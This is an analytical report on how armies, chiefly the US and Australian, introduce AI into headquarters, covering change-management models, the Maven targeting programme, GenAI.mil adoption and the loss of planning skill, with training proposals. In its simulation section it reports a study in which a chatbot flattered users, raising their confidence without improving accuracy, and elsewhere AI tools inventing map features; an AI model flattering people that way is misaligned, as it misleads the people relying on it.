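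The method gives no way to weigh the forces, and people sort them differently. Peatfield (2022), in *Technology and the Roadblock. When Change Meets Organisational Culture*, treats the constant turnover of military leaders as a restraint, but one of the US Army leaders he questioned listed it as a driver. Both views are reasonable, since a new commander may cancel a predecessor's project or start a new one.

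Lewin divided change into three phases: unfreezing old habits, moving to new ones, and refreezing. Refreezing fits badly with software that changes every few months. A headquarters can keep the duties around a tool stable, such as who checks a plan and what evidence they use, but it should expect to keep rewriting the instructions for using the tool's interface.

John Kotter's *Leading Change*, a business book from 1996, turns change into eight steps:

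1. Establish a sense of urgency.
2. Form a coalition with enough power to lead.
3. Create a vision of the result.
4. Communicate it.
5. Remove barriers so that people can act on it.
6. Produce short-term wins.
7. Build on them.
8. Anchor the new way of working in the culture.

A division following Kotter's eight steps might show the need for change with an exercise it lost because its plan came too late, and use a supply plan drafted in an hour as its first win. Kotter later said that the steps can overlap. The sixth step, producing short-term wins, needs care with AI, because an impressive demonstration is easy to arrange and may be poor evidence of how the system will perform on a difficult night with a failing network.

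### How an army differs from a firm

Kotter's book is popular at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers. In *Beyond Kotter's Leading Change*, Galvin and Clark (2015), who teach at the college, call the book a useful first step but say that graduates often find its model hard to apply and sometimes counterproductive. The model describes a change that one leader plans and drives from the top, whereas many military changes start in a unit and spread. Urgency is hard to convey from a distance, because experienced people on a remote base may find headquarters' messages artificial or even offensive. The US military also has hundreds of changes under way at once, all competing for the same money and attention.

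An army also has to stay ready to fight while it changes. Galvin's *Leading Change in Military Organizations* compares this to widening a road that drivers are still using, which takes far longer than building a new one.

Leaders often leave before a changeover is finished, and staff who have seen a successor drop the work learn to wait. Peatfield puts the usual rotation at 18 to 24 months. If a changeover takes nine months and starts at a random point in the commander's tour, the chance that the commander leaves before it ends is 50% for an 18-month tour and about 38% for a 24-month one. If the commander and chief of staff both serve 24 months, on separate schedules, the chance of losing at least one of them is 61%. Galvin recalls a chief of staff who signed the command's strategic plan as his last act in the job. His successor ignored it and started planning again.

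Differences in rank make it hard to tell whether staff who agree to a change actually support it. Galvin borrows a scale with seven levels of response to a change, from passion to active resistance, with compliance in the middle. An order can usually bring a staff to compliance. Staff who only comply will use the software, but they may not tell the general when it is wrong.

Galvin worries less about open resistance in a large, scattered force than about ambivalence, in which officers think "good idea, but why now?" or "but why here?" He considers these objections useful because they often concern a practical fault that the planners missed. Early enthusiasm does not reliably predict success either. He describes a company whose staff all supported a new computer project until problems during its introduction eroded their support and the project failed.

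### Ten leaders and Kotter's model

Peatfield, a US Army officer, wanted to know whether Kotter's steps would work in the Army. He sent a questionnaire to ten leaders, both officers and enlisted soldiers, with nine to 22 years of service. He reworded the steps so that the respondents would not recognise them, and asked whether each step mattered and whether their own organisation followed it.

All ten agreed that successful change needs a system or process, but just over half said their organisations used structured steps. Nine said their leaders created urgency when a change was necessary. Half said their leaders set out a clear shared vision, and two thought communication flowed freely. Most disagreed that their leaders asked subordinates for input before major decisions. Peatfield concludes that leaders consider Kotter's model suitable but that military culture hinders its use.

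The evidence for the model's suitability is thin. Few people would deny that communication matters, and the study did not compare units that followed the steps with units that did not. Peatfield had also served with all ten respondents, two of them in organisations where he held a leadership role. The sample included no platoon leaders or company commanders.

His finding about culture is more believable, because the respondents were criticising their own organisations and the pattern is specific. Urgency was common and consultation rare, as a hierarchy would tend to produce. That is a bad combination for introducing AI, because the organisation may not consult the person most likely to know that the new software will remove a check, such as the clerk who queries coordinates that fall in the middle of a village.

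### Four ways to run a change

Galvin offers alternatives to a single top-down plan. He adapts four approaches from Andrew Van de Ven and Marshall Scott Poole's 1995 review of theories of change. The examples below apply them to AI.

| Approach | How it works | Example | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Leaders fix the goal, phases and division of labour at the start | Installing the network and servers in every division | The plan outlives the conditions it was written for |
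| Compliance | Leaders set one standard, and units find their own way to it and measure the gap | No AI-drafted order leaves without a named reviewer | Units meet the standard on paper, or keep falling short |
| Experimental | Units try different methods, and the army spreads those that work | Three brigades each organise plan review differently | A method that suits one unit fails in another |
| Synthetic | Groups with opposing views reach a settlement, often a temporary one | Intelligence and artillery staffs share control of a target list | The dispute returns when money or threats change |

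Galvin expects leaders to combine the approaches, and an army adopting AI probably has to. It should not experiment with whether a reviewer is necessary, but nobody yet knows how best to organise the reviewing. If the army used the engineered approach for everything, it would fix how reviewing is organised before any unit had tried the work.

### How the 18th Airborne Corps brought in Maven

The Maven Smart System, the targeting software of the 18th Airborne Corps, grew out of an experiment that changed direction. In 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, set up a team to bring AI into military operations and put a Marine intelligence officer, Col. Drew Cukor, in charge. The Army first offered the team a military intelligence brigade as a partner, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. He found allies in Gen. Michael Kurilla and the artillery officer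 Col. Joe O'Callaghan, both of the corps.

The project therefore had sponsors at several levels. Probasco credits Work with providing money and political cover, Kurilla with championing rapid experiments, and O'Callaghan with running the project. Kurilla's successor, Gen. Chris Donahue, kept supporting the project, and Kurilla went on promoting the idea at US Central Command.

Probasco calls Cukor and O'Callaghan "trilingual" because they understood operations, technology and government contracting. Their knowledge of contracting mattered because flexible contracts let the team move from intelligence to artillery, replace suppliers and sometimes give two companies the same task to compare their answers. Someone who understood only operations and technology would have had to wait for a contracting office to make these changes.

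The team timed its 90-day development cycles to match regular exercises, so soldiers soon found out whether a new version helped. The corps could change its procedures at the same time as the software. At this pace, a commander on an 18-month tour sees six versions, which is enough to learn from a bad one. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them.

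Kurilla judged progress more by how efficiently the corps handled targets than by software milestones. This was sensible, because a finished feature that nobody uses does not count as progress under that measure. But a headquarters that copies the measure should also count wrong targets and missed ones.

The change caused friction. Moving the project to artillery used money that the intelligence community had planned to spend on its own work, and people in the Pentagon questioned the fast contracts. Some soldiers said bluntly that the software didn't work. They changed their minds after using it, but they remained somewhat sceptical and switched off algorithms when they saw the accuracy drop. A staff that feels free to do this is better off than one that always leaves the software on.

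### Can other units copy it?

Probasco studied one success, so the study would not include other units that may have had keen sponsors and short cycles but still failed.

The corps is also unusual. It deploys at short notice, and sent troops to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It attracts attention, talent and money that an ordinary division does not. Some companies worked for it at a loss, or before signing a contract, because they cared about the mission or wanted to test their products. They could hardly do so for the whole army, since providing four engineers to each of 20 headquarters would take 80 engineers.

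Galvin warns that senior leaders eager for new ideas often declare one unit's "best practice" a standard before anyone knows whether it suits other units. Those units then adopt the practice without the local conditions that made it work. Written records help a little. The Pentagon's inspector general praised how Cukor's team managed its contracts, but recommended that it document its methods for others.

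Tying updates to exercises, judging the tool by the unit's results, and letting operators turn it off should transfer to other units, but the patronage and the subsidised engineers will not. To find out how much the rest of the method depends on that support, the Army could try it in an ordinary division with an ordinary budget. Its current choices won't settle the question. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Pentagon team that helps units rework their routines around AI has been working with the 18th Airborne Corps and one of its divisions, the 82nd Airborne.

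### Slow agreement in Australia

For *Evolving towards military innovation*, Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023) interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one defence civil servant about using AI in command. In their account, officers argue about a technology, gradually agree on what it is for, and extend what the army already has. This account contradicts the common view that armies change only through painful upheaval.

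The officers disagreed about AI, but enthusiasts and sceptics both drew on the same two decades of attempts to digitise command. One officer called the latest programme "our third go". Equipping one brigade could take three years, long enough for a dozen of the corps's cycles. The army had bought battle management software from one country and radios from another, and then had to make them work together. The positions of friendly units appeared on screen so late that the map could be misleading.

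In a major exercise in 2017, a commander ordered the staff to use the system although they could not make it work usefully. They did the real work by other means and used the system to brief the commander, so to the commander its adoption would have looked successful.

Despite the complaints, Neads and colleagues find broad agreement among officers, who wanted faster operations and more freedom for subordinates. Many doubted the army's ability to introduce the technology more than the technology itself. The army responded by merging separate purchasing programmes and setting up an office to make new systems compatible. It also hired Microsoft to build software that turns spoken radio messages into text. This is a modest use of AI, but it fits the way soldiers already communicate in close combat.

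Gradual change gives officers time to find faults, and they are more likely to use something they helped to shape. But it is slower, and officers can come to agree on a mistaken idea, especially when allied armies share it. The interviews date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and record opinions about future systems. They show how officers come to accept a change, but not whether the Australian Army commands better as a result.

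### Two million users

The Pentagon has pursued speed and scale with GenAI.mil, a service that gives its workforce access to commercial chatbots. It had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified work (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). By late September the service had drawn more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

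Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that about three million workers have access to GenAI.mil, so roughly two-thirds of them used it that week. That is very fast adoption for any large organisation. But Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, classes about one in six of those with access as heavy users. The counts are also hard to compare, because Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, while other reports call them simply "users", which could include people who tried the service once.

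None of these numbers shows that work has changed. An officer who asks a chatbot to tidy an email counts the same as one who has rebuilt a section's planning around it. Officials have boasted of using the service to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Whether that saves work depends partly on how long the reports take to read. If the writer saves two hours but 30 people each need five more minutes to read a longer report, the organisation loses half an hour.

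The rollout resembles Galvin's compliance approach, where success is naturally measured by the share of people who comply. A poster in the Pentagon reads "I want YOU to use AI". Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, objects that "use" is the wrong goal and wants commanders to lead AI agents as they lead subordinates. His experience comes from agents he runs as a hobby, which is weak evidence for reorganising an army, but he is right that the goal should describe the work. A headquarters could measure how long a standard product takes from first report to final order, how many errors reach the units that receive it, and which meetings are no longer held.

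### An order of work for a headquarters

A headquarters should begin with one product, such as the daily supply plan, and follow it from the first report to the last order. A good first choice is something the staff produces often, where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm.

The project should first involve the people who make the product now, those who receive it, and those who would have to make it by hand if the tool failed. The network staff and legal adviser should join before anyone finalises the design. The project also needs a sponsor one level up who can protect its time and money, and a deputy who will still be there when the commander leaves. At least one team member should be a respected sceptic. Because rank discourages objections, someone outside the reporting line should collect them before the commander gives an opinion.

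The commander should then postpone some other changes, because a staff that has to learn a new tool, a new radio and a new reporting format in the same month will probably learn none of them well.

All this belongs to what Galvin calls the pre-launch phase, when a leader can still drop the idea easily. After the launch, people have changed their habits, and stopping takes further effort. The commander should therefore write down in advance what would end the project. For example, it could end if reviewers cannot keep up for two months running, or if total working hours after the second exercise are still higher than before the launch.

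**Routines should change first and posts last.** The morning briefing should change in the first week, because the AI tool only adds to officers' work if they still have to build the old slides. The written procedures should change next, including who reviews the output and who may switch the tool off. Shift patterns can follow once staff know when the review workload is heaviest. Posts should stay as they are until the tool has passed its tests and the new routine has continued to work after a change of key staff.

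For a time, the old and new methods have to run side by side. The headquarters must say which method's plan units should follow, or they may receive two different plans. If the old method takes 40 staff hours a day and the new one 15, running both takes 55, more than before the tool arrived. This period should include a busy exercise, a software update and a handover, and it needs an end date. Afterwards, staff could run the old method alongside the new one on one day in five, for an average of 23 hours a day. That would keep most of the time saved and still allow regular comparison.

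Decision dates can follow the exercise schedule, but whether the project moves on should depend on results. An arriving commander should review the project early and announce a decision, because silence encourages people to wait. Galvin lists five options: continue, modify, redesign, stop or undo. Stopping ends the effort but leaves existing changes in place, while undoing means restoring the old arrangement, which is itself a new project.

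In the late 2000s, the Pentagon replaced a civilian pay system based on length of service with one based on performance. Unequal pay and heavy paperwork made the new system unpopular, and Congress repealed it within a few years. The Pentagon then needed a plan to move employees back without taking away pay or status they had earned, and the episode left many of them hostile to the idea of performance pay. If a headquarters abandons a bad AI tool, its staff may likewise distrust the next one.

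### Signs that the change is failing

The warning signs are easy to miss from the top, because the official figures may look excellent.

| Sign | What it looks like | How to check | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow process | Officers keep a private spreadsheet and copy the result into the tool | Ask to see the working behind a briefed figure | Find out what the spreadsheet does that the tool can't |
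| Nominal use | Many people log in, but decisions rest on something else | Trace ten recent orders back to the evidence behind them | Drop the usage target, then fix or withdraw the tool |
| Posts cut too early | The staff shrinks while the old method is still needed | Count everyone's hours, including rear offices and contractors | Bring people back until the tool has passed |

Shadow processes can arise from practical concerns as well as stubbornness. Two of Peatfield's ten respondents printed his digital questionnaire, filled it in by hand and scanned it. One explained that he hadn't wanted to ruin the format. People often work around a system for reasons like this, and a ban would hide the workaround without removing its cause.

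Cutting posts early is the hardest mistake to reverse, and the staffing figures can make it look like a success. The Australian Army reduced a brigade headquarters on exercise from 250 people to 75, but it did so partly by having people elsewhere do some of the work over a communications link, so the reduction doesn't show that the army needs 175 fewer people. Galvin saw something similar when the US military merged its computer help desks. The merger saved posts, but users who disliked calling the distant new desk lost hours trying to fix problems themselves, and nobody counted those hours. A budget office should not be able to claim savings from AI until someone has counted the hours lost in this way.

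## Training, careers and the loss of practice

Staffing figures also leave out the loss of practice. A lieutenant who spends a year planning road moves learns how long a tank battalion really takes to cross a bridge, and can use that knowledge ten years later as a battalion commander. If software plans the moves, the headquarters gets its movement tables sooner but the lieutenant learns less. The army may then have weaker commanders in the 2030s, even if the headquarters performs better this year.

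### From less practice to missed errors

Officers who draft plans by hand make mistakes, which senior officers or exercises expose. After many plans, they have a sense of what normal figures look like. Officers who only review plans drafted by software rarely work out a figure themselves and, if the software is good, rarely see a wrong one. They therefore have little to compare a bad plan with when one arrives.

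A US brigade staff needed this kind of knowledge to catch AI errors during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its captains, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe how a plans officer talked through a defensive operation at the map for 20 minutes, and an AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order within half an hour. The AI tools got unit names wrong, invented plausible map features and gave travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline for this. The chiefs had presumably learned most of their trade before such tools existed. The captains can list only the errors that someone noticed, so their account doesn't show how many got through.

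Stenson, writing for the US Army's mission command centre, gives a simpler example in which an AI tool based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual. The mistake came to light only because the person setting the test was an expert.

A modest loss of individual skill can greatly increase the number of errors a team misses. At the division with the planning tool, two independent reviewers who each find 80% of the errors let through about one bad plan every four months. If their successors each find 60%, they will let through about one a month. These rates are invented, but they show why a headquarters that passed a test with today's officers can't assume it would pass with the next generation.

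The loss of practice will probably be uneven. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, by the US think tank SCSP, estimates the share of daily work that existing AI could heavily affect in 131 officer specialties. The share is about 47% for intelligence officers and 45% for logisticians, but 25% for infantry officers in peacetime. The estimates rely on a list of civilian work activities, and the infantry figure draws on a survey of only 11 people. If the estimates are roughly right, the officers whose work teaches them most about how a headquarters runs will also lose the most practice.

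### Whether simulation can replace staff work

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgement, and that AI erodes it. In their view, officers who keep deferring to software stop exercising judgement, and officers who all use similar models share the same blind spots. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers write out their reasoning for others to audit, practise challenging plans, and keep a manual fallback. Their case is theoretical, and they do not track officers over their careers to see whether judgement declines.

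One objection is that much staff work, such as reformatting slides, offers no practice in judgement. The Fort Polk staff used AI to extract tasks from orders and keep documents consistent, but the plans officer, the operations officer and the commander developed the courses of action by hand. The staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is faster than most brigades, and had more time to think about the fight. No similar staff did the same work without AI, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The division of work still makes sense, because officers spend less time typing and still do the work that teaches them tactics.

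Simulation could also give officers more practice than they ever had. An officer who fights two simulated river crossings one afternoon a week will complete nearly 100 in a year, probably more than most officers plan in a career. The officer also sees how each crossing turns out, whereas many real staff plans are never used. Defense.info's *Who Really Commands?*, a commentary on articles by Murielle Delaporte, endorses her call for AI opponents that react to officers' decisions instead of following a script.

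A simulation can teach only what its designers include. It may leave out things officers learn from routine staff work, such as a battalion that always reports late or a neighbouring unit that refuses to lend fuel trucks. A chatbot that comments on an officer's performance may also flatter the officer. In a Princeton paper reported by Defense One (2026), a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

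Defense.info warns that officers will lose initiative if training keeps rewarding them for following the machine's recommendation. Some exercises should therefore be winnable only by rejecting the machine's advice, and others only by accepting it. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* adds that simulations that reward victory without counting civilian harm can make leaders less sensitive to that harm.

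Simulation can probably give officers the repeated practice they need in tactical decisions, but it is less effective at teaching them how people and reports go wrong. An army could compare staff work alone with a mixture of staff work and simulation by giving each to a different group of lieutenants for a year, then testing both groups on an unfamiliar problem.

These skills may be worth preserving even if machines eventually do the fighting. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars and that any country insisting on human approval will lose. He still concludes that officers will need a deeper understanding of war than they have now. This is consistent with his prediction because people would have to set the aims and limits of an AI-controlled force, with little chance to correct them once fighting began.

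### Measured evidence of skill loss

No published study appears to have measured whether officers lose skill because they use AI. The West Point experiment tested cadets once, so it could not show a change over time.

The closest professional evidence comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several centres, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors' detection rate when working without AI fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference. Just Security applies the finding to the analytical work of national security staff. The comparison fits an image analyst searching drone video fairly well, but it fits a planner assessing a river crossing much less well.

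Experiments with civilians give firmer evidence about cause, over much shorter periods. In the trials reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some adults solved fraction problems with help from GPT-5 and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first trial, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers, which may have widened the gap.

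The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six percentage points.

| Group in the second trial | Solved after the AI was removed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI | 71% | 10% |
| Had AI and mainly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI and mainly asked for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 89% | 7% |

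The last three rows divide the participants who had AI by how they used it. They chose this themselves, so differences between the groups could reflect motivation as much as the AI. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and tested arithmetic that the participants had already shown they could do, and pay did not depend on their answers. The results may therefore show a drop in effort more than a loss of skill. A drop in effort would still matter to a headquarters in the first hour after its software fails, although officers in a battle have better reasons to keep trying.

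A school trial is more informative about people who are still learning. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students and gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The AI improved these students' practice results by 48%, but in a later exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer* notes that a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

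Other results are less worrying. *Epistemic Transfer* also cites an experiment in which AI helped people while they used it and the researchers detected no later loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the evidence, found effects on unassisted ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. The effects seemed to depend on whether the person or the AI did the thinking, though the review does not present this as established.

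The school trial gives an army good reason to worry about cadets and lieutenants, who are still learning. There is weaker reason to worry about experienced analysts, based on the colonoscopy study. Neither study measures what happens to planners over ten years.

### Proposals from Britain and Australia

In *Trust in AI*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that future commanders will spend more time framing problems and leading mixed teams of soldiers, civilians and technical specialists. They want officers to keep learning the work of command through posts in headquarters, with simulation as a supplement. They also want officers to study data and technology, including probability, earlier in their careers. They report anecdotal evidence that the British Army steers numerate officers away from operations and towards jobs such as buying equipment.

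Balis and O'Neill also defend intuition. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles and held back from reporting it because he sensed, correctly, that it was false. They advise commanders to investigate further when data and intuition disagree. The advice is sensible, but Petrov's story is famous because his hunch was correct, and hunches that turn out wrong are easier to forget.

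Balis and O'Neill expect headquarters to become smaller and flatter, which makes it harder for officers to learn there. They recommend keeping some posts where people can gain experience. Suppose a headquarters has 24 captains on two-year postings, and so trains 12 a year. If it cut those posts to four, it would train only two a year. To keep training 12, it would have to move captains on every four months, but Balis and O'Neill want key people to move less often so that teams have time to build trust. An army that wants small headquarters and long postings therefore has to pay for some posts whose main purpose is learning, or give officers that experience elsewhere.

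The study draws on interviews and literature from before ChatGPT, so it underestimates what AI can now do with loosely defined problems. Its warning about learning posts is more urgent as a result, because software can take over more of the work that junior officers do.

*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* makes similar proposals for the Australian Army. Leaders would practise in "AI-off" drills and develop their own courses of action to compare with the software's. Instructors would also give leaders plausible but flawed recommendations, so that overriding the software becomes "trained behaviour—not an act of courage". Every rank would learn the basics of AI, but the article says a Palantir executive exaggerated in claiming that soldiers need to know how to code. These proposals have not been trialled yet.

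### Careers for AI specialists

The US Army created a career field, 49B, for AI officers on 31 October 2025. According to *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (U.S. Army, 2025), these officers receive graduate-level training and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems. The first officers were due to transfer by October 2026, but DefenseScoop (2025) could not establish how many the Army wanted.

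In October 2026 the Army also inducted its first ten robotics technicians, warrant officers who program, build and repair autonomous systems and advise on their use in combat. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* that the Army made this a separate job because special forces soldiers already had too many skills to master. The Army is bringing in outside experts too. Three more technology executives joined its Detachment 201 in June, according to *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* (Sampson, 2026).

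The Australian article describes a different kind of specialist. In trials by Australia, Britain and the United States, an "AI officer" supervised the algorithms' decisions during operations. Someone who can retrain a model may not know whether its plan would get a brigade across a river, so an army needs to decide whether it is hiring people to build models, supervise them or do both.

When specialists are available, others may also be tempted to leave the checking to them. An AI officer can explain that a model has no data on a new type of bridge, but a planner still has to recognise that the bridge matters. The planner's section should remain responsible for the plan. Graduate school also leaves AI officers less time to learn command, so promotion boards will have to decide whether these officers can still lead units.

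### Choices for a training plan

Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, suggests sorting tasks into those machines should do, those people and machines should share, and those soldiers must be able to do without AI. Commanders would then train and test people accordingly. Canter's five stages of staff work are useful for this sorting: a request arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the staff produces a document, and someone follows it through. Analysis is the stage most worth protecting because it is where an officer learns to break down a problem.

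For the division with the planning tool, the sorting might look like this. The intervals and pass marks are illustrative.

| Task | Normal working | Practice without AI | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine fuel reports | Software does it | Every three months, as a section | Correct totals within two hours |
| Write an order from the commander's plan | Software drafts, officer corrects | Monthly | A battalion can act on it without asking for clarification |
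| Estimate travel time and fuel | Officer makes a rough estimate before seeing the software's | Weekly | Within 20% of a worked answer |
| Develop a course of action | Officers sketch one before opening the tool | For every major plan | An umpire judges whether it would work |

Every officer should be able to make those rough estimates, say what data a recommendation is based on and how old the data are, interpret a stated probability, and switch the tool off. Specialists need to know how the developers trained and tested the model, how to detect a change in its behaviour, and how to restore an earlier version. They should also spend time in an ordinary staff section to learn which errors would lead to deaths.

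New officers should learn a task by hand before they use software for it. After that, a training version of the tool could show questions and hints before the answer, since the school trial suggests this protects learning. The Fort Polk brigade's executive officer used AI this way, to generate awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

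Nobody has established how often officers need to practise planning by hand. A headquarters that already plans by hand one day in five could use those days for training. Over 240 working days, four junior planners taking turns would get 12 days of practice each. To find a better interval, several headquarters could test some officers one month after their last manual practice and others after three. If the second group does clearly worse, three months is too long.

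The check has to take place without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked AI for help later did worse alone than their results with AI suggested. A good record with the planning tool therefore can't replace a test without it. Each officer should work alone on an unfamiliar problem, and instructors should compare the result with the officer's earlier scores. Reversion drills test whether the whole staff can cope, but they can hide individual weakness because one strong planner can make up for several weak ones.

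The army should also test a sample of newly promoted majors to the same standard every year, and keep the results from their commanders so that nobody coaches for the test. If scores fall, it can restore learning posts or manual work while it still has people able to teach. The first test should take place soon, because most majors today learned to plan without AI, and their scores would provide a baseline that the army will not be able to measure in ten years.
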